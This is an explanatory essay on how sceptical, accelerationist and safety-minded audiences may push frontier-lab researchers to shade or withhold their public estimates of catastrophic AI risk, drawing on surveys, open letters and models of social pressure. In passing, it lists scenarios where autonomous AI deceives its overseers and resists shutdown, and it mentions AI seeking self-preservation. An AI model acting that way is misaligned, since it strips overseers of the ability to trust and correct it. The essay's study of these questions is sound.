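# How outside audiences shape what AI lab researchers say about catastrophic risk

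## What counts as overstating or understating a view of AI risk?

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the researchers who build those models think the technology could end in catastrophe, and they discuss this under their own names with audiences that want different things from them. Many machine learning researchers and journalists have treated talk of extinction as unserious. Accelerationists, whose online movement is called effective accelerationism or "e/acc", want AI development to go as fast as possible and mock such talk. People in AI safety circles more or less expect it, as do people in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good and that funded AI safety work early on. A researcher who cares what any of these groups thinks has a reason to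 adjust what they say. Whether researchers do adjust, and in which direction, matters to anyone who treats their statements as evidence about the danger.

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or deaths on a vast scale. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, a September 2026 Axios explainer, lists several ways this could happen: people could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems could deceive their overseers and resist shutdown, and AI could improve AI faster than humans can follow.

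People who take AI-caused extinction seriously are called "doomers" mostly by their opponents. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI safety scene around San Francisco, says in TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he has never heard anyone in that scene use the word for themselves. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, calls it a group signifier that shows the speaker belongs with e/acc. A researcher asked about extinction therefore knows that part of the audience may label the answer "doomer".

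### What a p(doom) counts

A researcher's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI leading to a catastrophe of this kind. The term is less exact than it sounds. According to Axios, Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Only Hubinger gave both a specific outcome and a period. Amodei gave the highest number, but he could be the least worried of the three about extinction, because things can go really badly without everyone dying.

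Other statements are conditional. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, wrote that if we build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) "without more robust alignment I expect we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. This is a strong claim about what would happen under that condition, but it leaves open how likely he thinks the condition is.

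Because "p(doom)" is loosely defined, a speaker can give different audiences different numbers without saying anything false. A researcher might privately put the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance of permanent loss of control at 25%. Asked for a p(doom), the researcher might say 10% at a machine-learning conference and 25% at an EA meeting the next week. Both answers are honest under some version of the question, but the two audiences come away with different impressions of what the researcher believes.

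Listeners can also hear more alarm in a statement than the speaker intended. Axios points out that inside a lab, a 10% chance of catastrophe may mean enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear odds that nobody would accept for a flight. A speaker whose audience misreads a number this way may have communicated badly but has not overstated their view.

### Who is listening

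*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that a sensitive question biases a respondent's answer only if four conditions all hold. The respondent must have some person or group in mind, called a social referent; think the referent can learn the answer, at least roughly; have an idea of which answer the referent prefers; and expect some bad consequence, even if only embarrassment, for not giving it.

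The conditions that Blair and colleagues described for surveys also help to sort the places where lab researchers speak. A paper's readers are peers who may later review the author's work or sit on a hiring committee, and the same people attend conferences. A podcast guest can guess the host's audience and has an hour to add qualifications. In a newspaper interview, the reporter chooses which sentence to print. On X, peers, accelerationists, EA friends and the employer all read the same post, so a researcher cannot fit the wording to each.

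With an open letter, someone else has already fixed the text and the researcher can only sign or decline, so pressure shows up as a missing signature rather than a lower risk estimate. In all of these settings, the statement appears under the speaker's name. An anonymous survey removes the second condition if respondents trust the promise of anonymity.

### Private belief as the yardstick

Researchers overstate their view of AI risk when they express more concern than they privately hold, and understate it when they express less. These definitions don't depend on the true level of risk, which nobody knows. A researcher who believes the chance of catastrophe is 15% and says so has reported their view accurately, even if the danger turns out to have been negligible. One who believes it is 40% but says 15% has understated their view, even if 15% is closer to the truth.

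Blair and colleagues formalize the same idea for yes-or-no questions. Let π* be the share of a group for whom the true answer is yes, and π the share who say yes among those who answer. The bias is δ = π − π*. A positive δ means overreporting and a negative one underreporting. If 40% of researchers were very worried and only 25% of those who answered a question about it said so, δ would be −15 percentage points. Because π excludes people who decline to answer, δ can differ from zero even if every answer is honest.

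π*, the view a person privately holds, is hard to establish because nobody can observe it directly. The economist Timur Kuran, whose work supplies much of the vocabulary for this subject, defines a person's private preference as the position they would take in a secret ballot (Kuran 1989, *Sparks and prairie fires*, a theory of why revolutions take everyone by surprise). No such ballots exist for researchers' views on extinction. Anonymous surveys come closest, but they have their own problems. Private conversation is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that senior people "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and admit to fear in private, but people may also adjust what they say when talking to a worried colleague.

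Some researchers may also have no settled estimate of the risk. The definition of δ assumes that each person has a single true estimate, so it does not apply to them. Someone who leans towards 5% after a reassuring experiment and 20% after a bad one could state either figure in good faith. If that person says 5% to sceptics and 20% to worried listeners, an observer cannot easily tell whether they are adjusting to the audience or their mood has simply changed.

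Social pressure can also change what people believe. In *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023), the social psychologist Dale Miller reviews a hundred years of research on how groups misjudge themselves. He describes cases in which people first follow a norm insincerely and later come to believe in it, while others keep following it insincerely and feel estranged from the group. When people do come to believe what they say, comparing their public and private statements will show no overstatement, even though social pressure produced the view.

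### Shading and preference falsification

Public statements can misrepresent a group of researchers' beliefs in two ways. One is shading, in which a speaker changes the wording or the number to suit an audience. The other is selective silence, in which people with some views speak less often than people with others.

Shading is a case of what Kuran calls preference falsification. His book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, as quoted by the economics site Econlib, defines this as "the selection of a public preference that differs from one's private preference". In Kuran's 1989 model, a person with private position x chooses a public position y to maximize R(y) + N(y|x). R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold y, and it grows with the number of others who publicly take that side. N is the satisfaction of integrity, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. Kuran assumes that people who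 back neither camp get no reputational reward, and that everyone does better by joining one of the camps than by stating a private view in between. People with the strongest convictions hold out longest when public opinion shifts, because they lose the most satisfaction by falsifying their views.

The same reasoning about preferences extends easily to beliefs, such as a p(doom). *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) applies it to perceptions of risk. In an availability cascade, a stated perception grows more plausible because more people repeat it. Some repeat it because they have learned from what others appear to believe, and some because they want to stay in good standing. Such pressure can inflate alarm as easily as muffle it, so we need evidence to determine the direction of any distortion among AI researchers.

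Research outside AI gives two rather different impressions of how much shading to expect. Econlib reports confidential interviews with 1,452 students at Northwestern University and the University of Michigan, of whom 88% said they had at some time pretended to hold more progressive views than they did in order to succeed socially or academically. But that figure includes students who did so only once, and it doesn't measure how far their stated views were from their real ones. Blair and colleagues estimated the size of the bias by comparing 30 years of list experiments, a survey technique that conceals each individual's answer, with the results of direct questions. The bias was typically under 10 percentage points and in some domains close to zero.

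That is a reason to begin with modest expectations, but not a strong one. A survey respondent usually faces one interviewer, while a researcher posting on X may face millions of readers, some of whom hand out jobs and grants.

### An illustration with numbers

A small model shows how pressures from several audiences could combine. It is an illustration and not a finding: nobody has measured its weights for AI researchers. A speaker privately believes b. Audience i expects to hear n_i, and the speaker cares about meeting that expectation with weight w_i, where a weight of 1 means caring about it as much as about stating the belief accurately. The speaker then states

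$$r = \frac{b + \sum_i w_i n_i}{1 + \sum_i w_i}$$

The formula comes from work on how opinions settle in social networks. The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen proposed averaging of this kind, and Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, show that it amounts to minimising a cost:

$$(r-b)^2 + \sum_i w_i (r-n_i)^2$$

The first term is the discomfort of departing from one's own belief, and the others are the discomfort of disappointing each audience. Because the terms are squares, a small departure from b adds almost nothing to the first term. A speaker in this model who gives any weight to a single audience with a different expectation will therefore always shift at least slightly toward that expectation.

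Suppose the speaker believes 15%.

| Audience | Calculation | Stated p(doom) |
|---|---|---|
| None that matters to the speaker | 15 / 1 | 15% |
| Sceptical (expects 2%, weight 0.5) | (15 + 1) / 1.5 | about 10.7% |
| Worried (expects 30%, weight 0.25) | (15 + 7.5) / 1.25 | 18% |
| Both at once | (15 + 1 + 7.5) / 1.75 | about 13.4% |

An observer who heard this person say 10.7% to one audience and 18% to another could tell, without knowing b, that the audience affects the answer, but not which figure is closer to b. When the person addresses both audiences at once, the stated figure is only 1.6 points from b. If the person cared slightly more about the worried audience, with a weight of about 0.43, the two pulls would cancel and the stated figure would be exactly 15%. So a speaker can state a belief accurately while under considerable pressure from both audiences.

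Whether a speaker's stated estimate shifts up or down depends on the speaker as well as the audience. Someone who privately believes 50% and addresses the same worried listeners, who expect 30%, would state 46%. Safety circles could in principle raise the stated concern of most researchers and lower that of the most pessimistic.

The speaker can also be wrong about n_i, which is only a guess at what the audience wants to hear. Suppose the sceptical audience would have been content with 10%. A speaker who knew this would state 13.3%, while one who thought they wanted 2% would state 10.7%. Misjudging the audience therefore lowers the stated figure by 2.7 points.

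Researchers are also one another's audience. Bindel and colleagues describe a row of three people with private opinions of 0%, 50% and 100%, each of whom gives a neighbour's stated opinion the same weight as their own private one. Their stated opinions settle at 25%, 50% and 75%, which keeps the average the same but halves the gap between the extremes. In another example, everybody listens to one celebrity, who listens to nobody. If the celebrity holds 100% and the followers privately hold 0%, each follower ends up stating 50%. In this model, each person's settled statement is a weighted average of the private opinions in the network, a result that *Efficient Algorithms for Relevant Quantities of Friedkin-Johnsen Opinion Dynamics Model* (2025) restates. A field whose members all watch each other could therefore appear to agree more than it does, and stated views in a field with a few very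 prominent voices could lean toward theirs.

The model leaves out a lot. Some people respond to mockery by taking a stronger position. A negative weight can mimic this (at −0.2 for the sceptics, the speaker who believes 15% states about 18%), but the weight then only describes the behaviour without explaining it. Real speakers often avoid numbers and say "serious concern" or "open problem", and no formula can determine what those words concede. If people join camps in the way Kuran supposes, statements should cluster at the extremes rather than vary smoothly between them. The model also holds b fixed, but a sceptical audience may have good arguments, and a researcher who lowers an estimate after hearing them has learned something. Above all, the model doesn't allow for a researcher who refuses to give an answer.

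### Silence and pluralistic ignorance

Suppose 40 of 100 researchers are very worried about catastrophe. If 10% of the worried researchers and 30% of the rest speak publicly, that makes 4 very worried speakers and 18 others. Someone who listened to all 22 would conclude that about 18% of the field is very worried, when the real share is 40%, even though every speaker described their own view accurately.

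If the two rates were reversed, the error would run the other way, and 12 of the 18 people speaking would be worried, or 67%. Only the ratio between the rates matters. If everyone became twice as willing to talk, 8 of the 44 people speaking would be worried, which is 18% again. Greater openness would correct the error only if the quieter group's rate rose proportionally more.

These sums describe what an outsider would conclude, but researchers also learn what their field thinks from what their colleagues say. Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group wrongly believe that the others disagree with them. Miller recounts one of the earliest demonstrations, by the psychologist Daniel Katz around 1930. Most white fraternity members told Katz that they personally had no objection to admitting students from racial minorities, but each of them thought most of the others did object,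 and most consistently voted to keep such students out.

One reason people misjudge their peers' views is that those who speak up are often unusual. At Vassar College, a liberal campus, a 1972 study found that students overestimated how liberal their classmates were, because the most liberal students and teachers were also the most conspicuous. The same mistake could happen in either direction at a frontier lab. Worried researchers might feel alone if the loudest colleagues are sceptics, as might calmer ones if the most frightened colleagues talk most.

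People can misread one another even in a small group where everyone sees everyone else. Miller describes an "illusion of transparency", in which people think their inner state shows more plainly than it does. The error is worst when they try to express disapproval without making a scene. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clearly they deliver criticism, but not how clearly they deliver praise. A researcher who says on a panel that alignment "remains an open problem" may think they have given a serious warning, while colleagues hear a routine caveat. Each of them may be softening their words in the same way while taking everyone else's softened words at face value.

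Shading and silence can then reinforce each other. In the example above, suppose the 4 worried speakers notice that they are 4 out of 22, decide that they are outliers, and 2 of them stop talking. That leaves 2 worried speakers out of 20. The political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann called this dynamic the spiral of silence. To show that it operates among AI researchers, one would need to measure both what they believe and what the same people think their colleagues believe, since researchers can disagree or stay quiet without being wrong about their colleagues' views.

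### Other reasons to say less, or more

A researcher who has no fear for their reputation may still speak differently in public and in private. A contract can forbid an employee to disparage the company or reveal what an unreleased model did in testing, and company rules may limit who talks to reporters and about what. When Samuel Marks, who leads a research team at Anthropic, wrote about extinction in September 2026, he first said that he was posting in a personal capacity, as Fortune (2026) reported. The disclaimer separates his view from the company's, but readers cannot tell whether a rule required it. Financial incentives can also affect what researchers say, often by encouraging them to sound more alarmed. Critics accuse the labs of talking up the danger to raise their valuations. Coxon answered that charge by pointing out that he had left before any of his equity vested, according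 to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Deliberate reticence is harder to distinguish from the effect of reputational pressure. A researcher may understate a view because a milder version will persuade more people, or because a frightening number might set off a panic or a race. Kuran's model excludes such motives by assuming that each person has too little influence on events to take it into account. That assumption is reasonable for one citizen among millions but doubtful for a well-known scientist at a frontier lab.

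In 2017 the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which belongs to the EA movement, published an estimate of between 1% and 10% for a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century. A commenter on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected, based partly on private correspondence with researchers, that more than 80% of specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. If the commenter was right about the specialists, the two figures still don't show whether 80,000 Hours feared looking foolish, hoped to keep cautious readers, or simply disagreed with the specialists.

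Some comparisons can at least roughly separate the explanations. A confidentiality clause covers particular information and applies whatever the audience, so it cannot easily explain why a researcher gives sceptics a lower p(doom) than EA friends in the same month. A company's media rule should stop affecting what researchers say after they leave, while concern for their peers' regard should continue. An anonymous survey protects reputations, so people who shade their answers out of embarrassment should be franker in one. People who shade their answers for influence have less reason to change them if they expect newspapers to print the results.

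## Does mainstream machine learning penalise open concern?

Lab researchers depend on their machine learning peers for reviews and jobs, so they have a reason to say less about extinction if those peers look down on people who bring it up. People with inside knowledge of the field have described such a penalty. Many machine learning researchers say nothing about extinction because they don't expect it, so it is hard to tell how much of the silence the penalty explains.

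### Failed promises and science fiction

Alan Turing already thought that machines would eventually take control. In *Facing AI extinction*, a New Scientist column of April 2023, David Krueger asked why so many of his fellow AI researchers played down the danger. He thought the main reasons were "cultural and historical". By 2012 several waves of excitement about AI had come to nothing, and most researchers had turned to narrower tasks such as autonomous driving and stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. Krueger thought that when people outside the field began to warn about extinction, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction.

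The best-known dismissal of that decade came in 2015 from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He was arguing that the problem was too distant for useful work today, but his comparison also made anyone who disagreed look silly. A young researcher could have answered the argument, but would have looked silly in front of senior colleagues.

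Krueger's experience suggests that researchers' silence about risk can sustain itself. Before deep learning took off, he knew the arguments that AI systems would seek power and resist shutdown, but he assumed that researchers had good reasons for not worrying. Ten years in the field convinced him that many of them didn't know the arguments. If other newcomers made the same assumption, they would have mistaken their colleagues' silence for informed judgement, and their own silence would have misled the newcomers after them.

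Krueger thinks the danger is real, so he is inclined to look for cultural explanations of why others disagree. He also mentions that they have a scientific reason to be reluctant, since no safe experiment can settle whether an AI system would kill everyone. A reviewer who rejects a paper on extinction because it has no experiments may be treating it like any other paper.

### Why a field that fears hype understates

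After many failed promises, researchers had good reason to fear being caught exaggerating. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argued that this fear had gone too far in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, thought researchers often responded to the hype around their field by "underclaiming", or making scholarly claims that imply the best systems are much less capable than they are.

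One of his cases starts with a 2017 experiment in which two researchers automatically altered the passages in a reading test to fool software but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original test and 39 on the altered version. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the altered version. Yet an award-winning 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems", and other widely cited papers did much the same.

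Bowman also took a random sample of ten language-model analysis papers from a 2021 conference. None studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which dates from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT scored slightly below chance, while a newer model with a nearly identical interface scored 96%. Someone who read only the analysis papers would have thought the technology much weaker than it was.

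All of this concerns what AI can do, and Bowman did not measure what anyone believed about extinction. But the two are connected, because a researcher who thinks language models only exploit superficial patterns has little reason to fear them. Bowman also warned that a field that underrates its systems will be unprepared for later ones, whose effects could be catastrophic if nobody plans for them.

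Not every error Bowman found points to social pressure. Citing an old result without checking which model it concerned may just be careless, and good analysis takes time. Bowman also describes researchers who stress a system's limits to discourage companies from deploying it. They shade their claims to gain influence rather than to avoid embarrassment. He expects this to backfire, because a company that sees the system working will stop listening to them.

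### What researchers guess about one another

The expectation of a penalty can deter researchers even if nobody ever imposes one. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, give the example of an early-career researcher who avoids a topic they consider important because they think colleagues don't value it and reviewers would reject work on it. If that researcher is wrong about their colleagues, the field loses the work needlessly.

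In May and June 2022, Michael and colleagues, including Bowman, surveyed NLP researchers to find out how often they misjudge each other's views. Respondents said whether they agreed with each statement, then guessed what share of the field would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The published results cover 327 people who had each co-authored at least two papers at the main NLP venues in the previous three years, about 5% of those who qualified. Americans were heavily overrepresented.

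A substantial minority of respondents agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. A narrow majority agreed with the milder statement that understanding artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for NLP researchers.

These answers rule out the simplest form of pluralistic ignorance, in which most of the field secretly feared catastrophe and each person felt alone. Respondents who considered a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible were right if they assumed that most colleagues did not. They could still have underestimated how many colleagues shared their view, which would also discourage them from speaking. But Michael and colleagues highlight different misjudgements in their summary. Respondents greatly overestimated how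 many colleagues believed that scaling up existing methods could solve practically any important problem in NLP, and greatly underestimated how many wanted to learn more from neighbouring fields.

NLP researchers thought their colleagues had more faith in ever larger models than they really had, which doesn't fit the picture of a field intimidated by its sceptics. Social media may be part of the reason. On Twitter, 18% of respondents posted routinely and 58% followed without often posting, so most people were forming their impressions from a fairly small group. In 2022 that group may have made NLP researchers look more enthusiastic about the power of AI than they were.

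### A sentence that many people could sign

In May 2023, after ChatGPT had brought AI to the general public's attention, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other society-wide risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. In a short preface, the organisation explained that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. It wanted to overcome this obstacle and create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared the concern.

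Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. A worried researcher can learn from an anonymous survey that others are worried too, but not who they are or whether they would admit it. A public list of names shows who they are and that they are willing to admit it. In Kuran's model, the first people to take a side suffer the most for it. An organiser can avoid this problem by collecting the signatures privately and releasing them together, so that nobody has to go first.

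The short text removed other reasons not to sign. It gives no probability, date, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed on all of these could sign it. The drafters also listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, dangers that respectable people already studied.

More than 350 people had signed the statement when it came out, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*. They included Hinton, fellow neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Well-known scientists at the labs signed too, including Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman of OpenAI and Shane Legg and David Silver of Google DeepMind.

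A signature gives only limited information about the signer's beliefs. People who put the risk of extinction at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both sign in good conscience. Lab employees' signatures are also weak evidence of courage, since their chief executives had signed the same sentence. After May 2023 nobody could credibly say that only cranks worried about extinction, but a junior researcher still couldn't tell from the list how much bringing up the subject at a conference would hurt their standing.

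The day after the statement, VentureBeat published an interview with Sara Hooker, who then led the research nonprofit Cohere for AI. She said that extinction had been a "fringe topic" at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, earlier that month, and that the few people who raised it there "said they felt marginalized because they were in the minority". This comes close to direct testimony of a penalty, and it is more credible because Hooker thought the subject got too much attention and had no reason to exaggerate its supporters' troubles. But her account is second-hand, and people can feel marginal simply because they are outnumbered, without anyone rejecting their papers.

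Others in the same article described pressure in the opposite direction. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, said that the heavy attention to extinction put social pressure on people who worked on present harms. Hooker described "almost a topsy-turvy world" in which the public took concern about extinction to be the field's dominant view. Both accounts can be accurate, because they concern different audiences. It was unusual for a researcher to bring up extinction at ICLR in May 2023, but anyone who told a newspaper that the real problem was bias in hiring software was contradicting the most famous people in the field.

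Sceptics suggested that the unworried researchers were the ones staying quiet. In *existential risk i dont get it*, a letter that Ng's teaching company deeplearning.ai published soon after the statement, the writer struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. The letter cites a remark by Chris Manning, a language researcher at Stanford, that the AI community has a "large, quiet majority" busy building things. On this account, outsiders hear mostly from worried researchers and so overestimate the alarm.

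### What the quiet majority thinks

Surveys are the obvious way to find out which side is right about the people who don't speak. The longest-running series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2023 its staff wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. According to its *FAQ* on methods, AI Impacts described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents, so that people with no interest in extinction risk would have a reason to take part.

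Each respondent received one of three versions of a question about the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions covered future AI advances in general, humans failing to control advanced AI, and the next 100 years. A separate question covered extremely bad outcomes. The median answer was 10% in one case and 5% in the others.

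*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people were asked the general version of the question and gave a mean answer of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median because some respondents gave very high figures. Their estimates ranged from 0% to 100%, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

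AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and released the results in September 2026. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up respondents' expectations of advanced AI as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

A team at University College London got a seemingly opposite result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024 and found that only 3.4% of those who said what worried them most named existential risk. A smaller survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), had both results. Severin Field, a fellow at an AI safety programme in Cambridge, found that most of his 111 respondents thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that many of them also thought people overstated those risks.

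| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | 327, in 2022 | Could AI decisions plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century? | A substantial minority agreed |
| AI Impacts | 2,778, in 2023 | How probable is extinction or similar disempowerment? | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260, in 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3.4% named existential risk |
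| Field | 111, published in 2025 | Should technical researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |
| Field | The same 111 | Are catastrophic risks generally overstated? | 43% agreed |

The London and AI Impacts figures are compatible, because naming a top worry is different from estimating a probability. A researcher might think extinction has a 10% chance and be certain that criminals will use AI for fraud. Asked for their top worry, they could sensibly name fraud, which is already happening. Among 100 researchers, 45 might put the chance of extinction at 10% or more while only 3 named it as their top worry, without any of them hiding their views.

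The London results also had no dominant worry. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the free-text answers into about 50 categories, and the largest, malicious use, received 10.6%. Existential risk got about a third as many mentions. A further 4.0% of answers concerned alignment and control and 1.0% human disempowerment, which could bring the total for these related worries to about 8%. A fear that terrorists would use AI to design a pathogen might well have been counted as malicious use. The London team asked an open question because they wanted to know what researchers worry about unprompted, and Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* includes their explanation that the answers were valuable for reasons other than predictive power.

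AI Impacts reports that respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. It rightly uses this to show that activists did not produce the headline figure, but the result may also be the most telling one on the question of silence. It means that many researchers came up with their 5% because somebody asked, so they aren't suppressing a conviction when they give a whole conference talk without mentioning extinction.

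In the 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views. A researcher in this group could sincerely give an optimistic interview and sign a warning in the same week.

### Objections to the surveys

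AI Impacts invited 20,000 people to take its survey in 2023. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that somebody would eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, answered the survey but later regretted it, because the questions invited speculation about extinction without naming a mechanism. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders close to effective altruism.

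Refusals like Dietterich's could inflate the results, since people who refuse are presumably less worried than those who answer. AI Impacts reports that about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. If all of them had answered and put the risk at zero, the share of people giving at least 10% would have fallen from 38–51% to roughly 32–43%. That is a noticeable drop, but it would still leave a large group of worried researchers.

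A much bigger group never opened the survey. Nobody knows what they think, but the invitation was vague, so the topic probably didn't put most of them off. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspects that junior people and people keen to be heard are more likely to reply.

The people who came to a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI were a heavily self-selected group. Their mean estimate of the risk before the event was 50.5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In the AI Impacts survey, about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them had answered like the Harvard audience, the remaining 90% would still have averaged about 12%.

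The London survey has similar weaknesses. O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed 4,260 responses, which is 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited. This is presumably why AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, compared with 15% for its own survey.

O'Donovan and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, which hides their uncertainty. AI Impacts concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and vary with the wording of the question. It also mentions another study in which people gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when researchers first showed them examples of rare events and asked for odds in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts this result would hold up widely. If it did, many respondents would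 have no stable estimate to overstate or understate.

### When low concern is sincere

Field's survey is small, and only about 10% of the people he emailed replied, but it comes closest to explaining why researchers are unworried. It collected no personal information, so respondents had little reason to fear for their reputations, yet 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks. If fear of colleagues were all that kept machine learning researchers from expressing alarm, this figure should have been much lower. Any wish to please the questioner would also have lowered the figure, since the survey came from a safety fellowship.

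The 77% who said that researchers should be concerned and the 43% who called the risks overstated add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both, unless many people skipped one of the questions. The two views are compatible. A person can think that nuclear engineers should worry about meltdowns and also that newspapers exaggerate them. But someone who holds both views can honestly express the first to safety researchers and the second to sceptics.

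Field found that people who thought others overstated the risks also tended to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and that humans can always turn off a system that misbehaves. Only 27% of all respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would do so. Researchers who believe that current methods won't lead to AGI have no reason to fear that the next few generations of models will take over. AI has advanced a great deal since these surveys, so some respondents may have changed their minds, but at the time their low concern followed from what they thought about the technology.

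Field suspects that unfamiliarity with the arguments leads people to call the risks overstated. About 63% of his respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since people who find a subject silly are less likely to read about it.

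Field also tested whether a short text would change respondents' opinions. He randomly assigned each person one of four, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a news article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. A text that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that machine learning researchers would become alarmed if somebody explained the arguments to them.

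Money can also shape sincere beliefs. Dietterich told VentureBeat that organisations which warn of extinction raise funds by convincing donors that the danger is real. He added that researchers like him get grants by convincing agencies and companies that better AI will bring benefits. Someone who has made that case in grant applications for 20 years may well have come to believe it.

### Does the penalty persist?

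By 2026 catastrophic risk was no longer a marginal subject. In July of that year 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond human ability to understand or control the resulting systems. That is more than three times as many signatories as the extinction statement had at its launch. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

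Schulman, who also signed the 2023 statement, said he signed this one because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He apparently thought that lab employees still underestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with them. The new statement is also milder than the 2023 one. It doesn't mention extinction, and it asks the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI down but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Many lab employees were willing to sign a warning about losing control, but that doesn't show they would be as willing to talk about extinction.

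Opinion in the wider field seems to have shifted too. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey of AI researchers in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Field had earlier asked a related question, and 42% of his respondents wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" and 7% never. The questions are too different to measure a trend, but both results suggest that around half of researchers want slower development. It is hard to treat such a common view as eccentric unless the people who hold it each think the rest of the field disagrees. Repeating Michael and colleagues' guessing exercise with this question would show whether they do.

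Conference programmes have also changed. ICML 2026, one of the largest machine learning conferences, included a workshop on AI that improves itself, which is central to many extinction scenarios. Three years earlier, Hooker had found that extinction was a fringe topic at ICLR. The workshop shows that self-improving AI has become a respectable topic, but it doesn't show that fear of it has, because such a workshop can attract people who want to build the technology as easily as people who fear it.

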